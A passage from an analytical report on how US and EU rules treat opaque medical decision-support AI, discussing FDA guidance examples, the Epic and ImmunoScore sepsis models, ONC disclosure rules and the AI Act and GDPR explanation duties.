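It is harder to say when only one treatment is appropriate. The guidance has no general test, though for diagnoses it mentions cases where the alternatives are "highly improbable". One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Doctors treating an infection can often choose between several reasonable drugs. If the software shows only one, its developer has in effect decided that the others are inappropriate, and the doctor may not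 realise that anyone made this choice.

The new guidance omits the FDA's 2022 argument that people accept single answers too readily. It still discusses automation bias, but only in general terms and in connection with urgency. Nothing in the intervening research suggests that the problem has gone away, and the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions on mammograms were not deciding in an emergency. But the old rule may have offered less protection than it seemed to, because a clinician who trusts the software can choose the first item on a prioritised list. Requiring developers to add inferior options to the list would not make anyone safer.

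At the 2022 webinar, the FDA said that software is a device if it uses a patient's diagnosis and biopsy results to pick a specific chemotherapy drug. The 2026 guidance adds an example of software that uses the same kinds of information to identify that a patient belongs to the population for which the FDA approved a particular chemotherapy drug. This software still gives a single answer, but the doctor can check the match herself in the drug's labelling. It is not a device if it also meets the fourth criterion.

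Commentators disagree about how much the 2026 guidance changes. Medmarc describes a significant relaxation and notes that the new version has not provoked a backlash like the one against the old version. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* (2026) finds some pragmatic relaxation but questions whether the changes are substantial. The change is large for risk scores, but hardly anything changes for software used in urgent decisions.

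### A mammography model and a list of depression treatments

In two examples near the end of the guidance, the software fails only the fourth criterion, because information is missing. Neither example is time-critical, and in both the clinician has the training to assess the underlying studies.

Example 31 is a model that suggests follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram. It uses her medical record, including the findings in the latest mammography report, but does not analyse the image itself. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and reports summary performance, measured by the cancers that later imaging and biopsy detected. The labelling gives the software's purpose, intended users, patient population and outputs. The FDA still classes it as a device because three things are missing:

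- The clinician does not know which information the model takes from the medical record or the radiologist's report.
- She has no details about whether the development and validation data were independent, including how the cases were distributed by site, breast density, ethnicity and other important factors. She therefore cannot judge whether the results apply to her own patients.
- She has nothing that shows the key variables that influenced the recommendations.

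A large training set and a good overall result are therefore not enough. But the developer could supply all three missing items without making the model less opaque. The last is an explanation of the model's behaviour, and the guidance does not specify whether it must cover each patient separately or how faithful it must be to the model. A feature-importance score might well be enough, despite doubts about whether such post-hoc explanations are accurate.

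Example 32 is software that ranks FDA-authorised treatments for depression by comparing the patient's diagnosis, demographics and other medical information with the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. The developer has identified the inputs, the users and the patients, but the clinician does not have the full reports of the studies. The software also does not identify which studies most closely match the patient, or show other considerations such as the warnings and contraindications in the labelling.

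The guidance describes an almost identical product that ranks chemotherapy drugs and passes the test. Its developer explains how it selected the studies, provides the full reports and summarises the strength of each study, including the number of patients and whether the trial was randomised. The software shows the basis of the ranking, the studies that most closely match the patient and the warnings on each drug's label.

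A doctor can use that information to judge the treatment as well as check the software. She can read that a drug prolonged survival in patients like hers, notice that the trial excluded people with heart disease, and decide against the drug because her patient has heart disease. Most of this information is clinical justification, and the developer of the mammography model could satisfy the FDA's objections without providing anything comparable. The fourth criterion has the same wording for both products, but in practice the FDA asks the mammography developer for facts about the model and the other developer for medical evidence about the treatments.

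### Reviewing one recommendation or trusting the tool

Suppose the mammography developer fills all three gaps, and the software recommends an ultrasound for a woman, naming dense breast tissue and a family history of breast cancer as the key variables. Her doctor can check that both are recorded correctly and compare her with the women in the training data. The doctor also knows that dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, which is a good medical reason for an ultrasound, but the software did not supply that reason. If the key variables were her postcode and the date of her last blood test, the doctor could see from the same disclosure that the recommendation had an odd basis, but not whether the woman needed the ultrasound.

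Validation results can also help the doctor. In a hypothetical validation study, the model recommends extra imaging for 1,000 women, and doctors find cancer in 30 of them. The doctor can use 3% as a rough starting estimate for her patient, and refine it if the developer reports separate results for women with dense breasts. Medicine routinely uses this kind of evidence. But if it is her only reason for ordering the ultrasound, she is following the advice because the model has a good record. That seems no different from relying primarily on the recommendation, which the fourth criterion is supposed to rule out.

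The FDA could reply that the statute concerns what the developer intends, that "primarily" leaves room for some reliance, and that a doctor who weighs the 3% against earlier scans, an examination and the patient's wishes is using her own judgment. This is a fair answer when she could have made a reasonable decision without the software, but much weaker when the model is valuable because it finds patterns doctors cannot see, since she then has little of her own to weigh against its advice. The 2017 draft avoided the problem by requiring that she be able to reach the same recommendation herself, but that would have excluded from the exemption most models that might improve on her judgment.

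The agency's public answers have mostly concerned the tool in general. When a participant in the 2022 webinar asked how much detail about a machine-learning algorithm would be enough, O'Leary mentioned how the developer trained it, in what context and on which populations, and stressed that the intended user must be able to understand the information. He also referred developers to the examples in the guidance. But in the 2026 version, the three examples that pass the fourth criterion rely on practice guidelines, on published clinical studies, and on a comparison of a lung patient's age and daily steps with those of similar patients. The FDA does not describe any of them as a machine-learning model. The mammography model, the only example under this criterion that the guidance describes as trained on a large set of cases, fails. The guidance lists what was missing from that example, and developers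 of opaque models have to infer from the list what would pass.

Covington lists AI among the subjects the new guidance does not address. At the town hall two months later, Deoras said that software using a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its recommendations. Such a model can write out medical reasons and cite studies for a particular patient, which is closer to the chemotherapy example than a list of influential variables. A doctor with time to read the studies could check whether they support the advice. But she could not tell whether the stated reasons had anything to do with how the model arrived at its recommendation, and the FDA has not said whether that matters.

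## Two sepsis warning systems and how US regulators treated them

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. It accounts for nearly a million hospital stays a year in the United States, according to an editorial by Habib (2021), and at least one in eight of these patients dies in hospital. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in much milder illnesses, so hospitals have been keen on software that screens for sepsis. Epic Systems added a sepsis model to its electronic health record software, and hundreds of hospitals turned it on even though the FDA had not reviewed it. Prenosis, a Chicago company, took its screening product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, through FDA review first.

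### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model is a logistic regression, a weighted sum of facts from the patient's record, and that Epic developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Weighted sums are among the easiest statistical models to interpret, but Epic kept this one proprietary, so it was still opaque to the hospitals.

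Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested. The published totals give this breakdown:

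| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's model caught 33% of the sepsis cases (843 of 2,552), and 12% of its alerts were correct (843 of 6,971). Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Epic's documentation had listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Doctors had spotted most of the flagged patients themselves. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, so the alerts could have sped up treatment in about 7% of all the sepsis cases.

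The two sets of results differ partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. One of the study's authors said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside evaluations.

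The later evaluation *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests another possible cause, the first version's use of antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises with the order partly repeats that suspicion. If doctors had been able to read the formula, they might have objected to this at once, much as the doctors in the pneumonia project could discuss the asthma rule. But nobody could have worked out from the formula that the model would miss two thirds of the sepsis cases in Michigan, and the researchers had to compare its scores with outcomes to find that.

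Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past records. The 2026 evaluation covered 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients.

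False alarms remain common. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop it within the next 12 hours. The threshold ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the evaluation left out some patients who developed sepsis in that hour. In Michigan, these excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

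The second version is harder to follow than the first and clearly more accurate. This seems to count against Rudin's view that simple models do about as well on structured data, but Epic also changed its definition of sepsis and let hospitals tune the model locally, which may explain part of the gain. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

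Both versions appear to count as devices under the FDA's guidance since 2022. But when the FDA authorised the ImmunoScore, MedTech Dive pointed out that hospitals were already using sepsis tools the agency had not reviewed.

### Disclosure rules for record software

Another part of the federal government, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic health record software. Hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so vendors have a strong reason to comply. In its HTI-1 rule, ONC (2024) added new certification requirements for decision support.

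From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The attributes included who built and funded the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. People often compared the list to a nutrition label or called it a "model card". Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

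All of this information describes the tool and does not explain a particular patient's score. Most of it also comes from the developer. If the rule had applied in 2018, a hospital would presumably have seen Epic's own figures for its model, which were much better than those the Michigan researchers later obtained. A careful reader might still have asked for a local test after noticing that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes.

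In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the model-card requirements as part of HTI-5, a deregulatory rule. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The agency received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association, whose members use these tools, asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged.

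ONC finalised HTI-5 in October 2026. It dropped many of its proposals, removing 14 certification criteria instead of the planned 34. But the final rule still removes every source-attribute requirement and the risk-management requirement for predictive tools, as The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) explains. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, less than two years after the disclosures became mandatory.

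ONC may be right that few clinicians read 31 facts about a model while treating a patient, but the people who decide whether a hospital should buy the tool are more likely to read them. Two years is a short time to find out whether the facts helped those people. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that developers may still have obligations under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws. A large hospital system can demand the same information in a contract, or test the model itself as Michigan did. Smaller hospitals are probably less able to do either, and health systems commonly install sepsis tools without any internal validation, according to the 2026 evaluation of Epic's model.

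### The Sepsis ImmunoScore

The FDA (2024) authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore on 2 April 2024, the first time it had authorised an AI tool for sepsis. Clinicians can use it for adults in the emergency department or hospital when they suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. A clinician orders the ImmunoScore like a laboratory test and gets one result, whereas Epic's model recalculates its score for every patient every 15 minutes.

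According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, the algorithm uses up to 22 inputs: age, six vital-sign measurements and 15 blood-test values. Twelve are compulsory, including procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, two markers of inflammation that hospitals do not routinely measure in all such patients. If one of the other ten is missing, the software estimates it from the rest. A random forest of 1,000 decision trees then produces a score from 0 to 100 and places the patient in one of four risk categories. Although the FDA has published the model's general design, the model is opaque because nobody could follow 1,000 trees by hand.

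Prenosis validated the model on stored data and blood samples from 746 patients at three hospitals. Panels of three physicians read each patient's record, without seeing the score, and decided whether the patient had sepsis. The AUC was 0.81 when the majority decided, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.86, and 0.84 among patients on whom all three agreed. The target was 0.75. The results by category cover 698 patients:

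| Category | Score | Patients | Patients with sepsis | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 12.2 | 232 | 7 (3.0%) | 0.11 |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | 157 | 20 (12.7%) | 0.53 |
| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | 276 | 101 (36.6%) | 2.09 |
| Very high | 87.2 and above | 33 | 23 (69.7%) | 8.33 |

The likelihood ratio compares how common a rating is among patients with sepsis and patients without it. A very high rating, for example, was about eight times as common among those with sepsis.

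These results are not directly comparable with those for Epic's model. Every ImmunoScore patient was already suspected of having sepsis, while Epic's model screens all hospital patients, few of whom have it. The evaluation of Epic's second version also excluded scores produced after sepsis had begun, but 99 of the 151 sepsis patients in the ImmunoScore study already had sepsis when the result arrived. When those 99 were excluded, leaving the 52 who developed sepsis later, the share of patients with sepsis still rose from 2% in the low category to 50% in the very high one.

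The summary describes the validation sites as independent of those used for training and tuning, but its tables list two of the three validation hospitals as tuning sites, with 180 tuning patients between them. Even if no patient appeared in both groups, this overlap makes the validation a weaker test of how the model would perform in an unfamiliar hospital.

The FDA was concerned about the seven sepsis patients in the low category, because a low score could delay their treatment. A further analysis showed that none of the seven died in hospital and one went to intensive care within 24 hours. Among all the sepsis patients, 13% died and about a third went to intensive care. The FDA concluded that sepsis patients whom the model scores too low tend to be less ill. This is reassuring, but seven patients are too few to confirm it, and their doctors treated them without having seen a low score.

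### What the ImmunoScore shows the clinician

The result screen has a behaviour explanation for each patient. It uses SHAP, the feature-importance method based on Shapley values, to sort the patient's inputs into those that increased the score and those that decreased it. The software estimates the SHAP values by random sampling. The screen also shows each measurement, when staff took it, and which inputs were unavailable.

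The summary includes a sample screen for a patient with a score of 92. The inputs that increased the score include a respiratory rate of 63 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 77 and a temperature of 39.9 °C. A doctor can see immediately that the patient is dangerously ill, or that someone entered the wrong respiratory rate. The inputs that decreased the score include a normal result on a kidney test and a white blood cell count of 11.5.

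That last item may puzzle a doctor, because 11.5 is slightly above the usual range and a raised white count is a well-known sign of infection. The likely reason is that the method compares the patient with the average patient in the training data. Those patients were all suspected of having sepsis too, so many of them would have had higher counts. The screen therefore describes the calculation correctly, but a doctor who reads it as medical reasoning could conclude that a raised white count is reassuring. The summary includes a warning that the relationship between inputs and score may be complex, and that clinically abnormal values sometimes contribute little.

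The score runs from 0 to 100, so it is also easy to misread as a percentage. The labelling includes a warning that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis.

### The special controls for sepsis software

The FDA's order did more than authorise one product. It created a device type, "software device to aid in the prediction or diagnosis of sepsis", and set seven special controls for it. Other companies can now bring similar software to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent, provided they meet the same controls:

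1. clinical testing on a representative population, using data separate from the training data, with results for subgroups;
2. tests of how errors and gaps in the inputs affect the output;
3. software verification, validation and hazard analysis;
4. a human factors assessment showing that users can operate the device safely and interpret its results;
5. information necessary to interpret the output, presented alongside it;
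6. labelling that covers the development data, validation results, inputs, outputs and known limits, and warns against using the output as the sole basis for a decision about sepsis;
7. a plan for monitoring performance after the product goes on sale.

None of these controls requires an explanation of an individual output. The fifth comes closest, but it specifically mentions only a summary of the data, the validation results and a description of how to interpret the outputs. A manufacturer could write these once and show the same text for every patient. The controls do not mention feature importance, so a competitor could leave out the SHAP display and still comply.

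The FDA treats over-reliance as a risk of these devices and addresses it through the human factors assessment, the labelling and the information that accompanies the output. This is more demanding than its approach to usability testing for software outside device regulation. Developers of such software have to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, but the FDA does not check the model's accuracy before sale. The agency does check the accuracy of sepsis software, whose developers can leave the basis of each score undisclosed.

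### Principles for other reviewed devices

The FDA's general documents on machine learning show the same preference. In 2021 the agency and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for good machine-learning practice. These include using representative data, keeping test data independent of the training data, and monitoring models after release. Under one principle, developers should consider how well the clinician and the model perform together. Another lists the information users should receive, including the basis for the model's decisions "when available". An international forum of device regulators published its own version of the principles in January 2025.

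The three regulators' 2024 transparency principles contain the same qualification. Under these principles, developers should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when that is available, which it is not for many opaque models. Neither set of principles is binding.

Shawn Forrest, an FDA engineer, told a 2023 conference that developers with an explainable algorithm should explain it so that users can "second guess it if they need to" (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Providing context to AI/ML products may address explainability says FDA*). If the algorithm is too complex to explain, he said, developers should supply evidence, perhaps clinical evidence, as context. He thought that users of many devices need to know the limitations and not the inner workings. But clinical evidence about a device does not by itself enable a doctor to second-guess a particular output,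 which was his reason for wanting algorithms explained.

Forrest also mentioned that the FDA was working on guidance that would consider model cards. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software includes an example of one. The draft recommends what developers should include in an application to market a device, from a description of the model and its data to plans for monitoring performance. In the same year, ONC proposed to stop requiring model cards for record software.

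### Testing generative AI as if it were a clinician

A sepsis score has 22 inputs and one number as its main output, so a developer can test it on a few hundred patients and report an AUC. This method does not suit generative AI, which produces text and other content in response to open-ended requests. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments.

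The paper does not commit the agency to any approach. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises its reasoning. These devices can accept almost any input, give different answers to similar questions and change when a supplier updates the underlying model. Testing every possible input is impractical. The FDA is therefore considering an assessment of competency, inspired by how clinicians train and qualify, in two stages:

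- **Benchmarking** would test the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and ability to generalise, without involving patients.
- **Clinical confirmation** would provide evidence that it works in real or realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, this could mean running it on past records, letting it run alongside normal care without influencing treatment, having it talk to actors playing patients, or conducting a randomised trial.

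The paper would rank risk on two scales, one for what the device does, from giving information to acting on its own, and one for the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A risk score would rank lower on the first scale than a strongly worded instruction to act. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

The comparison with clinicians is attractive because doctors qualify by passing examinations and working under supervision, without anyone examining how their brains work. Examiners have long experience of how people learn and fail, so they can assume that a person who answers a sample of questions well will cope with similar ones. They have much less experience with generative models, which can fail in unfamiliar ways. A doctor's colleagues can also ask for her reasons and hold her responsible for them.

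The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, objected to generalised "competency". It wants the FDA to test defined tasks, such as choosing suitable treatment options or recognising when to escalate care, and to identify where a system performs reliably and where it does not. It supports the two scales in principle but asks for objective criteria, since the line between informing a user and directing an action is not obvious. The Chamber's members have an interest in narrower, more predictable tests, but the objection is still a good one because a high overall score could hide a serious weakness in one task.

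RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA had received more than 500 comments by the October deadline, and that they expressed competing views.

Relying more on monitoring after sale would require someone to do the monitoring and act on the findings. Epic's first sepsis model had been on the market for about three years before the Michigan results appeared, and more than 100 organisations were still using it four years later.

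### The case for judging models by performance

The philosopher Alex John London defends this general approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Like Babic and colleagues, he compares opaque models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism, and they still use lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it works. London argues that doctors are often more certain that a treatment works than why it works, and that theories about mechanisms have often turned out to be wrong. Patients could be worse off if regulators insisted on explanations at the expense of accuracy. The link between low spinal-fluid glucose and bacterial meningitis gives his argument some support, since it held up after the explanation taught to medical students was abandoned.

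The analogy with drugs sets a high standard of evidence, however, because a drug trial measures whether patients who take the drug do better. The ImmunoScore validation measured whether scores calculated from stored data matched physicians' later judgments, and no doctor in it acted on a score. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues report high accuracy for the product in *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, but say only that it could "potentially" improve decisions and outcomes. The cardiac arrest software in Copenhagen had good results on past records that did not carry over to practice, and the pneumonia models would have passed a test on past records with the asthma pattern intact. If evidence of performance is to take the place of explanation, it should come from use in practice.

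Even with results from a good trial, a doctor cannot tell which individual patients have been misclassified. In the ImmunoScore study, seven of the 232 low-risk patients (3%) had sepsis. A doctor who treated all 232 as unlikely to have it would be wrong about those seven, and knowing the 3% rate would not help her identify them. Results for subgroups narrow this down somewhat, but they are still averages.

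Defenders of tested performance can answer that doctors face the same problem with any blood test and deal with it by combining the result with what they already know. The likelihood ratios let them do the same here. If a doctor thought a patient had a 50% chance of sepsis, the odds were 1 to 1, and a low rating multiplies them by 0.11, which leaves a chance of about 10%. If the doctor thought the chance was 90%, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 1 to 1. The chance is then still around 50%, so the doctor should probably ignore the reassuring label.

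The arithmetic works only if the score adds new information. If the doctor's suspicion came from the patient's blood pressure and temperature, the model has already used both, and multiplying the odds counts the same evidence twice. She needs to know at least what the model's inputs are, and the special controls require the labelling to describe them. The inputs do not include the patient's medication. If she knows that her patient takes steroids, which can suppress a fever, she has a medical reason to distrust a low score that depends heavily on a normal temperature. The SHAP display could show her that the score depends on temperature in this way, but she would still have to think of the steroids herself while looking at a screen that displays "Low".

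## European Union law on explaining medical AI

In the United States, a developer can keep its software outside device regulation if clinicians can review the basis of the recommendations. The European Union has no such exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease, however well it explains its recommendations. In a 2017 case about French prescribing software, decided under the older device rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a program is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses.

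In Europe, companies and hospitals may instead owe other people an explanation. These duties come from the Medical Device Regulation, the AI Act of 2024 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The AI Act calls the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name the "provider", and the organisation that uses it, usually a hospital, the "deployer".

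| Provision | Who informs whom | What they provide | Advice that a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer to user | Instructions covering purpose, performance and risks | Covered |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Enough transparency to interpret the output | Covered from August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider to the people overseeing the system | The means to understand and override the output | Covered from August 2028 |
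| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Covered only for listed uses, such as emergency triage |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation in charge of the data to the person concerned | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | Usually not covered |

### What device law requires

The Medical Device Regulation does not require an explainable model. The manufacturer has to manage the device's risks, validate the software according to the state of the art, and show through a clinical evaluation that the device is safe and performs as intended. It also has to reduce the risk of use errors, taking into account the knowledge and training of the intended users. A neural network whose reasoning nobody can follow could meet these requirements, much as sepsis software can meet the FDA's special controls without showing the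 basis of each score. If tests showed that doctors misread a score shown without an explanation, the manufacturer could add one or choose another remedy.

Most decision-support software falls into a risk class that requires review by a notified body, an outside organisation that checks devices before sale. Under the AI Act, AI software that is itself a medical device counts as "high-risk" if it needs this review, and Articles 13 and 14 apply only to high-risk systems.

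### Transparency and human oversight

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people and describe the data used to train and test it.

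Under Article 14, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system during use to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, particularly when it makes recommendations for people to act on. The article calls this tendency "automation bias".

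Awareness is a modest goal, since a provider could presumably achieve it with a warning and some training, without testing whether clinicians catch the system's mistakes. Knowing about a bias also does not necessarily protect anyone from it. The hospital has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Both articles are about understanding the system. Neither requires a clinical justification for acting on its output.

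### Two readings of Article 13

On the stricter reading, Article 13 rules out an opaque model unless the provider adds something that helps the deployer understand individual outputs. The duty covers the system's design as well as its manual, and Article 14 refers to interpretation tools and methods. The EU's lawmakers also treat opacity as a risk in itself. The recitals (introductory reasons) of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the AI Act, list "a lack of transparency" alongside bias and poor accuracy as risks that the Act addresses.

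On the other reading, adequate documentation satisfies Article 13. The article does not prescribe an explanation method or require an interpretable model. The provider must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that some lawful systems will have no such ability. In their paper on explainable AI (XAI), *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) note that the Act uses "transparency" broadly, to include technical documentation and information about what a system can do. They cite Gyevnar and colleagues, who warn against treating the transparency requirements as concrete engineering instructions and think that explanation methods can contribute to transparency but cannot provide it alone.

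The second reading fits the wording better, but it still requires more than a long manual, because the deployer has to be able to interpret the output. For example, a doctor can learn a good deal about what a "High" rating means from the ImmunoScore's validation results, even if she never looks at the feature-importance display. Documentation may be less helpful when the output is a treatment, such as a drug dose, because the software's overall success rate does not explain why it recommended one dose over another.

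Technical committees at the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that will spell out the AI Act's requirements in more detail, and may settle much of what those requirements mean before any court does. Once the EU has formally recognised such a standard, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers.

### An intensive-care planning tool

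Hummel and colleagues apply the AI Act to a real intensive care product that is still in development. When a unit is full and new patients need beds, a coordinator must decide who can safely move to another ward. The software predicts figures such as how much longer each patient will need to stay, and the coordinator makes the decision.

Two of the five authors work for the company developing the tool. Two others are researchers who advised the Swedish government during the negotiations over the Act, and one of them is a former appeals court judge. The fifth is a professor who checked the analysis from outside. The developers added explanations to overcome problems with acceptance and trust. This aim can conflict with oversight, because explanations may make people overconfident.

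Overall, the paper concludes that explanation methods can contribute to transparency and human oversight but cannot fulfil every obligation in the Act. Providers also need measures such as technical standards, risk management and legal assessments. The paper adds that the Act mostly regulates providers and deployers and barely addresses the needs of end users, such as the coordinator.

Explaining a single prediction can help meet several of these duties. Suppose the tool predicts that a patient needs only one more day of intensive care and lists the inputs that shortened the estimate. If the list includes a breathing measurement that belongs to someone else, the coordinator can discard the prediction. The explanation has then helped her interpret the output (Article 13) and override it (Article 14), and helped the hospital meet its duty to use suitable input data. The developers could also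 use such lists during risk management to look for strange patterns, as the pneumonia researchers did with asthma.

The same list would do little to help the provider meet most of its other duties. The Act requires automatic logs, protection against cyberattacks, a quality management system and technical documentation. It also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider has to establish by testing.

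Even a perfectly faithful list could mislead the coordinator, because a stay in intensive care also ends when the patient dies. If the developers did not separate deaths from recoveries in the training data, the model might predict a short stay for a patient who is close to death. An experienced clinician would probably notice the error in an obvious case, but only by using her own medical knowledge. The Act does not require the provider to supply medical reasons why a particular patient can safely leave.

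The tool also helps ration beds, the kind of decision for which Babic and colleagues would prefer an interpretable model. The AI Act has no rule calling for interpretable models when treatment is scarce. A patient who has to give up a bed may want an explanation as much as the coordinator does, but Articles 13 and 14 give patients no right to one.

### Which patients can use Article 86

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on a high-risk AI system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

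The right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which sets out high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Most medical software is high-risk under Annex I, a list of product safety laws that includes the Medical Device Regulation, and is therefore outside Article 86. Annex III does include a few uses connected with health care:

- deciding whether people are eligible for public services, including health care, when a public authority uses the system or someone uses it on the authority's behalf;
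- assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance;
- evaluating and classifying emergency calls, or setting priorities for sending help;
- triage of emergency patients.

The cardiac arrest software in Copenhagen would probably be on this list because it evaluates emergency calls, but a sepsis alert on an ordinary ward would not. Software for emergency departments is harder to classify. A product that decides whom doctors see first is a triage system, while one that helps diagnose a patient already under a doctor's care probably is not, even if both use the same model. The intensive-care planning tool chooses between patients, but moving someone out of intensive care is not clearly emergency triage.

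Where Article 86 applies, it could bring a patient closer to a clinical justification than any other provision, because the hospital has to explain the main elements of its decision as well as the software's role. If a nurse put a patient with chest pain at the back of the queue, a list of influential inputs might describe the software's role, but the patient could reasonably expect to hear the nurse's medical reasons too.

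### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The GDPR's right to an explanation comes from its rules on access to personal data. When an organisation makes certain automated decisions about someone, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading interpretation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned a mobile phone contract.

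An operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It lost in 2019 but gave her no further information, and the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK then sued to have the ruling enforced.

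Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal. A court-appointed expert thought she needed the formula, her value for each factor, the intervals within which different data received the same value, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, to check whether the explanation was true.

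The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so that they can contest the resulting decision. The company must give a concise, easily understood explanation, even if the system is complex. Neither a mathematical formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either.

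The Court suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation rather than a feature-importance score. In the invented pneumonia example, the patient would be told that their score would have been 24% instead of 8% without asthma. The patient can understand that more easily than a Shapley value and use it to challenge an incorrect record.

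The words "actually applied" could make it harder to rely on post-hoc explanations that only approximate the model. The Court did not rule on such methods, but it held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the assessment that led to the refusal and the one it sent to CK, so a plausible account of a different calculation is not enough.

The Court ruled that the company cannot decide for itself what to withhold as a trade secret. It must give the information it considers protected to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see, so some details may stay secret. EU law therefore does not allow a national rule, such as the Austrian one in this case, that generally denies access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

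A hospital that has to answer a patient may never have seen the formula of the proprietary model it bought, whereas Dun & Bradstreet had calculated CK's score itself. Such a hospital would need a contract that obliges the vendor to help.

### Advice that a doctor reviews

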